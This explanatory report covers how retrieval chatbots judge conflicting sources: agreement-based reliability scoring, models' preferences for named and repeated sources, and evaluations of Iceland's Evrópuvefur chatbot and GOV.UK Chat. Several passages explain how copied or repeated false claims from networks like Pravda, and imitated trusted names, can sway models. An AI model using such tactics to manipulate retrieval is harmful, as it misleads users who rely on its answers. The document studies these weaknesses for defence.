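If nobody has rated the sources, software can estimate their reliability by comparing them with one another. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this before users ask anything. A model answers a set of test questions from each source's documents separately, or replies "I don't know". Each source starts with one vote, and the software provisionally treats the answer with the most votes as true. A source's estimated reliability, *w*, is the share of its answers that match these winning answers. The software converts this into a weight, *v* = *N* × *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources, then repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle. With three sources, a source gets a weight of zero if its answers match the winning ones a third of the time,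 which is about what random choice among three answers would produce.

Suppose three websites answer the same ten test questions. Site A gets all ten right. Sites B and C get six right each but never miss the same question, so the correct answer wins every vote by at least two to one. A gets *w* = 1.0 and a weight of 3 × 1.0 − 1 = 2.0, while B and C each get *w* = 0.6 and a weight of 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. A user then asks for the last day to register to vote. A gives the correct date, 1 March, and B and C both give 8 March. A simple majority would choose 8 March, but the weighted vote chooses 1 March by 2.0 to 1.6.

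The result changes completely if C copies everything from B. B and C are still right on six of the ten test questions, but now they make the same four mistakes and outvote A. The software counts those four wrong answers as true and lowers A's score for disagreeing.

| Site | Right answers out of ten | Weight if B and C err on different questions | Weight if C copies B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
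| B | 6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| C | 6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The wrong date now wins by 4.0 to 0.8. No site has become less accurate, yet the best one has the lowest weight.

Hwang and colleagues report good results under favourable conditions. One experiment used nine simulated sources, some right 90% of the time and others only 10%. Weighting made no difference when one source was unreliable, but when seven were, it gave the correct answer to 56% of questions, compared with 33% for a simple majority. The method also scales, because the system needs to consult only the four most reliable sources with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text the model processed by 99% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

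However, the researchers generated each simulated source independently. A wrong source gave one of nine false answers at random, so two wrong sources rarely gave the same one. On the real internet, bad sources often repeat the same false claim, as the sites of the Pravda network do. Honest newspapers also repeat the same mistakes when they print the same faulty agency report.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real sources, checking claims by two politicians and posts by one X account against Google News results. They estimated that one politician was right 17.5% of the time, close to the 16.5% implied by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For the X account, which shared breaking news, they estimated 66%, when the true figure was 74%. The estimate was too low because there was less coverage to compare recent posts with. They expect the method to work less well on specialised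 subjects for the same reason. It also needs regular updates, and would be slow to detect that someone had hacked a reliable account.

### Allowing for copies

Copying between sources was a problem before chatbots. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), which covers methods for working out which of several conflicting claims is true, notes that some of these methods assume sources do not copy from one another. Independent sources tend to agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong.

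Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, shows what happens when that assumption fails. Her sources were 13 AI agents rather than websites, but several ran on the same underlying model and made similar mistakes. On a set of 160 multiple-choice exam questions, the largest group was six agents that were right less than half the time. Several standard methods that score sources by agreement ranked this group as the most reliable. One of the best-known methods answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for a simple majority vote. The same method beat the majority vote on simulated agents that were independent, so its poor result was due to the shared errors.

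Her remedy is to make a group of near-copies share roughly one vote, so each of six copies counts for about a sixth of a vote. This raised accuracy to about 72%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. In the example of the three websites, B and C would have half a vote each and together would tie with A, so other sources would have to decide between them.

To apply the discount, the software has to identify which sources belong together. Berti-Equille grouped agents either by their underlying model or by how often they gave the same answer. Websites could be grouped by owner instead of model, but ownership is sometimes secret, as with the network behind the Kalamazoo Beacon. Looking for shared mistakes seems more direct, but it failed when the copies were in the majority, because their answers then counted as true and they appeared to make no mistakes.

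On the exam questions, the discount also did worse than a simple majority in most cases where the largest group was the best one, because it discarded good votes. Berti-Equille found no way to tell whether the largest group was the best without knowing some of the correct answers. When she knew the answers to 20 questions, picking the agent that was most accurate on them beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three of the four question sets. An institution with experts on its staff could easily check 20 answers, but the website that did best on them might have nothing on the next question.

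### Combining agreement with a prior

Some recent systems score individual statements instead of whole sources, since a good website can contain a false sentence. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) break documents into short subject-relation-object statements and have a language model rate how credible each one is. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on three sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Hwang and colleagues object to this general approach because it relies on the model's own knowledge to judge retrieved information, when retrieval is supposed to supply what the model does not know.

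Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, combine agreement with a weak prior. Their software takes sentences from the retrieved passages, checks which ones support or contradict each other, and gives each sentence *c* a score:

*s*(*c*) = log(1 + *n*) + α × trust + β × relevance

Here *n* is the number of supporting statements, trust is a prior for the website, relevance is the retrieval score, and α and β set the weights of trust and relevance. Because of the logarithm, each extra supporting statement adds less than the one before. Eletter and colleagues deliberately keep the prior weak so that a single trusted site cannot override broad disagreement among the other sites. This is sensible when the trusted site is wrong, but it is a drawback when an electoral office has the right date and many sites have copied the wrong one.

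If the remaining sentences contradict each other too much, or come from too few websites, the system discards them and the model answers from its training. The researchers used a model to insert errors into retrieved passages, then tested the system on four sets of questions with long answers. With errors in half the passages, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 54 for factual accuracy with ordinary retrieval and 83 with the new method. With errors in all of them, it scored 40 and 78. These tests were much larger than the one on 120 health documents, but the inserted errors tended to contradict one another. A network such as Pravda would instead produce the agreement across many websites that the system checks for.

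When every passage contained errors, nearly all of the improvement came from discarding the documents, since GPT-4o-mini scored 76 with no retrieval. Discarding them suits a general-purpose chatbot whose model can answer accurately without them. But a public service that promises answers from vetted sources would be giving its users unsourced answers, and would do better to tell them that it had found nothing reliable.

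## Do models prefer reliable sources, and can they be taught to?

Filtering and ranking determine which documents reach the model, but those documents can still contradict each other. If an electoral office's page gives 1 March as the last day to register and a forum post gives 8 March, the answer may depend on which source the model favours. A source preference is a model's tendency to follow one kind of source when sources conflict. Models acquire these preferences in training, and the sources they favour are not necessarily right.

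### A test with invented sources

This tendency is hard to measure with real sources. A model may side with a health agency against a blog because it learned the fact in training, not because of the agency's name. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by using fictional facts and invented sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's profession, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts. They attributed each version to a made-up government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

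They tested 13 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model saw the two versions as tables, followed by a question with two possible answers. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave each answer, first without sources and then with them. Their measure of source preference is the change:

SP = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

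Here A is the answer that the source of interest supports. Suppose the tables disagree about whether a fictional person, Sarah Kim, is an architect or a surveyor. Without sources, a model gives "architect" a probability of 0.60, perhaps only because that table comes first. When a civil registry is named as the source for "architect" and a social media user as the source for "surveyor", the probability rises to 0.75, so SP is 0.15, or 15 percentage points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability of "architect" rises from 0.40 to 0.57, so SP is 17 points. The average, 16 points, is the model's preference for the registry on this question.

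All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Eleven models produced the same ranking when they could also reply that the question had no answer, though most of them rarely did so. The models also tended to side with newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

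Asking a model which sources it finds credible does not reliably predict which source it will favour when they conflict. Schuster and colleagues compared models' direct answers with their behaviour when facts conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other in practice.

Nothing in the experiment made the government agencies right more often, so the ranking measures credibility rather than reliability. It looks sensible, but Schuster and colleagues do not recommend it as a standard, because lobbyists can capture institutions and marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account.

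### Repetition reverses the ranking

The researchers then showed the models three tables, one from a government agency and two identical ones from the same social media user. The second copy added no information, yet every model now favoured the user's version. The repetition shifted the average preference by 30 percentage points.

Two variations help to explain why. When the two identical tables came from two different users, the shift was 34 points. When a single table named both users in its heading, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second supporter.

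People show a similar illusory truth effect, rating a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found a related pattern in retrieval-augmented generation. With one or two supporting documents, only distinct evidence changed a model's answer. With many documents, paraphrases of the same evidence changed the answer more often than distinct evidence did. The effect varies between models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested models in a simulated social media feed. Repetition raised one small model's truth ratings more than its other ratings, raised all of another's ratings equally, and left a third slightly sceptical.

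Susceptibility to repetition is a practical problem for any chatbot that searches the open web, where the Pravda network republishes the same stories across many domains. Schuster and colleagues tried to correct it by prompting the model to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to be influenced by simple repetition. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

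### Training a model to disregard repetition

Their stronger remedy is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. Here both start as the same small model, Gemma-3-4B. The teacher stays fixed and sees each claim once. The student sees the same input, and also a version in which one table appears twice. Training pushes both of the student's answers toward the teacher's answer by reducing this quantity:

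loss = 0.2 × *D*(teacher, unrepeated ‖ student, unrepeated) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher, unrepeated ‖ student, repeated)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.70, but the student, before training, gives it only 0.40 when the social media user's claim appears twice. The second term penalises this difference and shrinks as the student's probability moves back toward 0.70. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's when the input contains no repetition.

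The training data covered 12 entities and used only newspapers and private people as sources. The researchers tested the student on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, and prompted it to consider credibility.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
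| Government against social media user | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

In the first row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, while the student kept 72.5% of the original preference. In the second row, repetition bias fell by 78.3%, and the preference for government became stronger.

These figures come from one small model answering multiple-choice questions, and they combine the effects of the training and the prompt. The method preserves whatever preference the teacher had, good or bad. It also brought the result for two users with separate tables closer to the result for two users sharing one, which is right only if one user copied the other. Removing duplicates before they reach the model would be simpler. Schuster and colleagues accept that this would work in their experiment but expect it to be harder with real documents.

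### Real news outlets

Invented sources cannot show whether models favour the more reliable of two real ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), using 132 news sites that other researchers had already scored for reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that one of the outlets had given a figure, which ranged from a third of the true value to three times that value, and asked again. If a model takes reliability into account, its answer should change more when the outlet is more reliable.

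The models barely favoured reliable outlets. When the researchers compared a more reliable outlet with a less reliable one, the more reliable outlet had the larger effect on the model's answer in only 51% or 52% of cases, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

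When asked, the models could rate the outlets' reliability with some accuracy, but their answers only partly reflected those ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the outside scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings.

These results are compatible with the clear ranking Schuster and colleagues found. Schuster and colleagues compared sources as different as a government agency and an anonymous user, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with each other. Schuster and colleagues also used fictional facts, which the models could judge only by their source, whereas in the test with real outlets each model had already given its own answer.

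Source names can strongly influence which text a model chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets attached, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models tended to have strong preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed on how to rank the outlets.

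Some of these preferences depended sensibly on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, the models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. But the models did not always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such gaps by imitating a trusted name.

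Newer models that run their own searches also show these preferences. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on finding products, hotels and research papers. They looked at pairs of results where one met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the model selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically selected the worse result 68% of the time. The figure was 2% with the sites reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

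Shopping and hotel booking differ from answering factual questions, but one cause of the preference probably applies to both. When a listing did not give a price, the models' explanations for their choice sometimes included that the site was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. A model may similarly rely on a publisher's reputation when the retrieved passage does not answer the question.

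### Political leaning in citations

Two of these research groups' questions meet in political news, where an outlet's name indicates both its reputation and its politics. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one article from a left-leaning US outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet about the same event. They measured the lean in the models' citations as follows:

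CPI = (left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations) × 100%

The results ranged from 5% to 10.6%. At 10.6%, about 55 of every 100 citations go to the left-leaning article and 45 to the right-leaning one. Ordinary retrieval software showed much less lean when it ranked the same articles, so most of the lean must arise when the model writes its answer.

The lean shrank when the researchers removed the outlets' names, and largely reversed when they swapped the names between articles. GPT-4o correctly classified outlets as left- or right-leaning from their names 99.8% of the time, but articles from their text only 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues obtained a similar result with three articles on each of 3,855 news events, where swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose.

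A chatbot that favours reliable sources has to take account of who published a page, so not every effect of a name is a fault. Favouring certain outlets is justified if they are more accurate, but neither experiment measured this. The lean could reflect real differences in the quality of the outlets, political bias learned in training, or both. A designer could hide all the names, but Dai and colleagues advise against this because the model would lose a useful sign of which pages to distrust.

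### Human experts and other models

A source's label can also state whether it is a person or a machine. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes/no questions and told them how others had supposedly answered. The others were friends, human experts or other LLMs, and their answer was wrong about half the time. This is how often the models followed a wrong answer from a unanimous group of nine:

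| Type of question | Nine human experts | Nine other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models answered about nine in ten of the reading and reasoning questions correctly on their own, so the experts often led them to abandon a correct answer.

Nine friends influenced the models about as much as nine LLMs did, so being human did not by itself give a source more influence. In a second experiment, one person and one LLM gave opposite answers. When the models changed their original answer, they moved toward the person's in 81% to 95% of cases if the person was an expert, and in 28% to 40% if the person was a friend. The experiment did not include an LLM described as an expert, so the word "expert" may explain most of the effect.

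Other studies find a more general preference for human authors, but its size depends heavily on the task. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 13 models judged which of two passages better matched a literary style. They chose the AI-written passage 49% of the time without labels and 64% of the time when it was labelled "human". The overall effect of the labels was about 2.5 times as large as in human readers. By contrast, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that naming an LLM as the author lowered some models' agreement with a text by less than one percent.

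A label may have less effect when the model can check the answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changing the stated author of an answer moved reliability ratings by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale, but the models corrected every wrong answer in the matched tests whichever author was named. Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment with experts who were wrong shows that being able to check an answer does not reliably protect a model from a misleading label.

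### What instructions can change

Telling a model to be fair has worked badly. Khan and colleagues found that an instruction not to favour any news source did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Dai and colleagues asked for unbiased answers and citations, the lean to the left grew in nearly all cases.

Telling a model to ignore a particular source does not always work either. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two documents while disregarding the unreliable one, and no model excluded it completely from its summaries. In one pairing, the unreliable document influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

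Instructions seem to work better when they give the model a specific step or criterion. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate an outlet's reliability before reconsidering their answer, the correlation between reliability and how much the answer changed rose from about 0.03 to 0.09, which is still very low. In a shopping test by Khan and colleagues, one model chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48%.

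Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of instruction. Telling models that a site's address had no relation to its prices had almost no effect, but telling them that the less preferred shop was usually cheap reduced how often they chose the preferred shop by 7 to 23 percentage points. The second instruction works by replacing one assumption with another, and the designer has to know in advance which source the model undervalues.

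Software can also search for a better prompt. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced the influence of outlets' names, so other prompts may work where simple instructions fail. A public service could, for example, list trusted domains in the prompt, which is more specific than asking the model to use good sources.

### What training can change

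*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment suggesting that models can learn which sources to rely on without being told. The researchers gave famous people random aliases, then trained a model on definitions of the aliases, such as that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about them, such as that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the second never did.

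The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions and answers. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the tag that had marked accurate definitions before. It had learned to absorb more from the source that had been right, although nothing in the text explained what the tags meant. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn without any procedure designed for that purpose.

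The effect was small but grew with model size. For reasons that remain unexplained, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third, previously unseen tag than with the accurate one. In this experiment, "accurate" meant only that a definition agreed with the rest of the training text. Copied errors could therefore mislead a model that learns this way, as they can mislead software that scores sources by agreement.

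Later work attached real source names to training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) added each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, and offers the preliminary hypothesis that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens (fragments of text) to match the test results of ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores gave no such benefit in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that they did help if they were fine-grained enough. These gains support the hypothesis only indirectly, because a model that learns faster does not necessarily favour the better source when sources conflict.

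Song and colleagues found more direct evidence that training can create a source preference. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Each pair involved two products from invented shops, and the better response always chose the product that met more of the user's requirements. After training on data in which one shop offered the better product in 80% of pairs, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the shop had offered the better product in only 20% of pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

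The same method could weaken an existing preference. Before training, three models chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of equal comparisons. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

A developer could probably use this method to make a model favour reliable sources by training it on conflicts in which the reliable source is usually right. But the models in the experiment learned a shortcut, choosing the shop even when its product was no better. A model trained this way might favour an outdated official page over a newer, correct one. Including such cases in the training data might help, though the experiment did not test this.

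### Giving the model a credibility label

A model can also learn to use credibility labels that someone else supplies, so that it does not have to know every source in advance. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) calls this credibility-aware generation. It adds a credibility level *c* to each retrieved document *d* that the model receives with the question *x*:

*y* = LM(*x*, [*c*₁, *d*₁], [*c*₂, *d*₂], …)

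Here *y* is the answer and LM is the language model. This differs from using a reliability prior to rank documents, because a document with a low score can still reach the model, which is supposed to give it less weight.

Jiang and colleagues' more recent ReliableRAG system develops this idea. They tested it by adding three false documents to each question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In one version, they gave every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every false document a score of 1. This sets an upper limit on what the labels can achieve, because it assumes that someone already knows which documents are false. In the other version, a language model assigned the scores, as it would in real use.

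Even a correct label helps only if the model uses it properly, and models may not do so without special training. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. The prompt told them which option a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its choice should have no influence. If it is right 0% of the time, its choice should count against that option. Both models shifted toward the predictor's choice in both cases, and they shifted more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

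Models may do better with a record of what a source got right and wrong than with a single score. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other agents based on past interactions. A designer who has only a score for each source should be cautious about putting it in the prompt, because a model that reads "10% reliable" beside a claim may become more likely to repeat it. By contrast, when retrieval software multiplies a document's similarity by 0.1, the document's rank can only fall or stay the same.

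## What happens when a public service restricts its chatbot to vetted material?

In 2026 the University of Iceland compared two chatbot designs for Evrópuvefur, its information service on the European Union. One answers only from the service's vetted archive, and the other searches the open web. Evrópuvefur opened in 2011 during Iceland's earlier bid for EU membership and went largely dormant after it stalled in 2013. Einarsson and colleagues asked reviewers to judge answers from both designs before the relaunch planned for the referendum of 29 August 2026.

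### How the test worked

The service had no users yet, so the researchers generated the questions. They took passages from esbvaktin.is, where a doctoral student tracks and fact-checks the referendum debate. They grouped the passages by theme and had a language model write questions from each group. The resulting 287 questions were weighted toward reasoning rather than simple facts. The largest groups were about the positions people take in the debate and the reasons behind policies.

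The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini models, answered every question twice. In archive mode, it received the closest matches from about 670 vetted articles and was instructed to base its answer on them and to say so if they did not contain enough information. In web mode, it ran its own searches and was instructed to prefer domains on a trusted list and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

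The reviewers were five social science students (three master's, one doctoral and one undergraduate) whom the university chose for their knowledge of European affairs. They produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. Each evaluation consisted of seven yes/no judgments on whether the answer addressed the question, was accurate, used relevant sources, contained nothing invented, kept to a suitable scope, read well in Icelandic, and was fit to publish with minor edits. Reviewers could also flag any cited source they considered unfit.

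### What reviewers objected to

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187) and 6% of the archive answers (16 of 262). They applied different criteria to the two groups, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much better the archive's sources were. They could flag a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant, and an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. The form had no option for flagging an archive article as one-sided.

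Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for untrustworthiness. Only about one citation in ten was flagged, but a web answer cited 5.8 sources on average, so a much larger share of answers contained at least one flagged citation.

Reviewers explained most of these flags in a comment. They most often objected that the page came from a partisan outlet (17 of 77 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available (15). They rarely said that a page was false. One reviewer flagged a page when the chatbot used it to establish a fact, but accepted the same page when the chatbot used it as evidence of what people were arguing.

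Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster openly opposed to EU membership, received the most flags. Vísir, a mainstream news site, received eight. Every complaint that a Vísir page was untrustworthy concerned an opinion piece contributed by a member of the public. A list that allows or blocks whole domains could not separate these pieces from the site's own reporting.

### The cost in unanswered questions

Web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, and archive answers in 48.5%. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, web mode alone addressed 82 and archive mode alone addressed eight.

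When archive mode failed to address a question, it usually declined to answer. Of the archive answers that did not address the question, 87% included a statement that Evrópuvefur's material was insufficient. The statement also appeared in 70% of all archive answers, so reviewers must have accepted many answers that contained it, presumably as a caveat about part of the question. The archive had little on the current debate because it ends in 2013. But archive mode also failed to address 55% of the questions about historical context, so some of the gaps may have existed even when the archive was up to date.

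The table combines these rates with the reviewers' accuracy judgments to show the approximate trade-off per 100 evaluations. Figures are rounded.

| Mode | Addressed the question accurately | Addressed it with inaccuracies | Did not address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 43 | 5 | 52 |
| Web | 78 | 14 | 9 |

Archive mode avoided about eight inaccurate answers per 100 but lost about 35 accurate ones, roughly four for every error avoided. If declining to answer does no harm in itself, these figures justify the restriction only when a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as an accurate answer does good. That may be true for a question about someone's right to stay in a country, but it is less likely for a general question about fisheries policy. The calculation leaves out the quality of the sources, which was the reason for the restriction.

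Einarsson and colleagues consider an honest refusal close to what a public service should want, and recommend expanding the archive instead of letting the model answer without it. The reviewers sometimes seem to have agreed, since the published percentages imply that they rated about a fifth of the archive answers that did not address the question as publishable with minor edits.

### Comparing only the answered questions

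The archive looks much better when the comparison includes only evaluations in which the answer addressed the question.

| Criterion | All evaluations: archive / web | Answered only: archive / web |
|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 71% / 81% | 89% / 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85% / 79% | 92% / 81% |
| Fit to publish with minor edits | 52% / 67% | 87% / 72% |

Part of the change occurs simply because a refusal often fails several criteria at once, so removing refusals raises the archive's scores on all of them. The archive's lead is statistically significant on language and fitness to publish, but not on accuracy.

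The two sets of questions also differ. Archive mode mostly answered when it had a suitable article, whereas the web answers include many questions that the archive could not handle. This tends to make archive mode look better, because it is scored only on the questions it answered. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both modes answered, but the researchers do not report one. They do report a comparison on the 179 shared questions that drops the first criterion but keeps the refusals. In that comparison, the web answers passed an average of 4.75 of the remaining six criteria, and the archive answers passed 4.19.

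The archive answers were therefore good when the archive covered the question, but this does not show that vetting the sources improved the answers. The archive may have covered the easier questions.

### Why good writing did not reveal bad sources

Einarsson and colleagues tested whether an editor could catch weak sources by looking for weak answers. They compared web answers that had a flagged source with those that did not. The flagged answers addressed the question (90% against 93%) and kept to a suitable scope (90% against 95%) almost as often, and 73% of them read well, compared with 83% of the unflagged answers. None of these differences was statistically significant, but all favoured the unflagged answers, so a larger sample might have found a small effect.

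The likely reason is that the same model writes every answer. The chatbot summarises an angry, badly argued opinion column in the same even prose as a report from the statistics office, so the reader no longer sees the signs that the column is less reliable.

Reviewers who looked at the sources judged 47% of the flagged answers fit to publish, compared with 81% of the others. The same reviewer flagged and judged each answer in one sitting, so the judgments are not independent of the flags. An ordinary user who reads the answer without opening the links would have much less information for judging it.

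### A list of trusted domains in the prompt

Web mode cited these pages despite its instructions. To measure the instructions' effect, the researchers ran all 287 questions through web mode twice more, once with the full prompt and once without the section on choosing sources. That section listed the trusted domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic government bodies, statistics offices and some news outlets.

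With the section, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed domains, compared with 12% of 1,330 without it. The instructions nearly doubled the share, but about four in five citations still went elsewhere. Because the researchers removed the whole section, the test measures the combined effect of the list and the advice to avoid blogs and partisan sites.

Naming domains in the prompt was therefore far weaker than a filter on the search. The instruction to decline seems to have worked well in archive mode, where the model could compare the retrieved articles with the question. In web mode, the search tool determined which pages the model saw, and for many questions in Icelandic it may have returned few or none from the listed domains.

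The 21% figure measures how closely the chatbot kept to the list, not how good its sources were. Nobody reviewed the pages cited in this test, and some good sources were not on the list, including Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV.

### The missing broadcaster

RÚV is the most widely used news source in Iceland, and in a national survey more people rated it politically independent than any other outlet. The chatbot never cited it in the 287 web answers prepared for review. In the prompt test, the same model with the same search tool cited it 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

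The list cannot explain this, since RÚV was not on it and removing the list changed nothing. Einarsson and colleagues identify two differences between the original answers and the prompt test. The runs took place a few days apart and recorded citations differently. The model wrote its references as ordinary text at the end of the original answers, but in the test it had to fill in a structured list of citations, and the researchers then followed any redirecting links to their final pages.

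Some of the discrepancy could be a counting error. If the original references included redirecting links that nobody followed, RÚV pages might have gone uncounted. But this would not explain why Útvarp Saga appeared in 30 of the original answers and received only 10 citations in each half of the test, so the chatbot probably also chose different sources. The 35% figure therefore describes one configuration of the chatbot, and an institution that changes how its chatbot formats references would need to check the sources again.

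### How firm are the results?

The reviewers had to look at the sources to judge them, so they could see which mode had produced each answer. This may have made them more generous toward their own university's articles. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and those reviewers agreed 66% of the time about whether the answer addressed the question. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the modes rather than create one, so the large gap in coverage is probably real. A keyword search for the archive's refusals, which did not depend on the reviewers' judgment, also supports this conclusion.

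The evidence for the flags is weaker. There were only six answers in which two reviewers each flagged a source, too few to estimate how consistently they did so. The reviewers, as students of European affairs, may also lean toward the EU and distrust its opponents. But a purely political explanation is less likely because they also flagged an article by the European Movement, which supports membership, and only 15% of the public in the national survey rated Útvarp Saga politically independent.

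The test covered one service, one subject and one language with about 370,000 speakers. Real users might have asked simpler questions than the generated ones. The same fact-checking site supplied the material for the questions and the list of trusted domains, so any bias in its choices could have affected both.

It is unclear whether the chatbot opened to the public before the vote. The reviewers had edited 103 answers and marked them ready for publication, but it was up to the service's editors to publish them. According to The Brussels Times' *Iceland votes against EU membership talks* (2026), 52.8% of voters rejected new talks, and a renewed debate on membership is unlikely before 2028. The archive went without updates for more than a decade after the previous talks stalled, and this could happen again.

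### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has put a similar design into public use with GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how officials first tried to break the system in internal tests, before 1,000 users were invited to a private pilot. GPSJ, a public-sector magazine, quotes the government's admission at the time that some answers were less accurate than GOV.UK requires and a few contained invented information.

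Later versions of the chatbot did better. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every requirement for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the answers they rejected answered only part of the question.

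If the 90% applies only to questions the chatbot answered, then of every 100 questions within its scope, about 79 received an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none. These questions are not comparable with those put to Evrópuvefur's archive mode, whose results look much worse. The British figure leaves out questions that government guidance does not cover, whereas the Icelandic questions came from a current debate and the researchers counted every gap in the archive as a failure. GOV.UK also has staff who keep its guidance up to date.

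In the British pilots, the chatbot also refused some questions on subjects the guidance covered, because users had worded them too ambiguously for it to answer with confidence. The developers therefore had it ask a clarifying question in such cases, which lets a service answer more questions without adding sources. Clarifying questions do not help people who want an adviser to look at their personal records, which the chatbot cannot do.

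The Government Digital Service evaluated its own product, and some of its evidence is thin. It reports that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful, but its study of the app analysed only 45 survey responses. It also says, without giving the figures, that the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government.

GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, at first without publicity (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026). In May, the app had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026).

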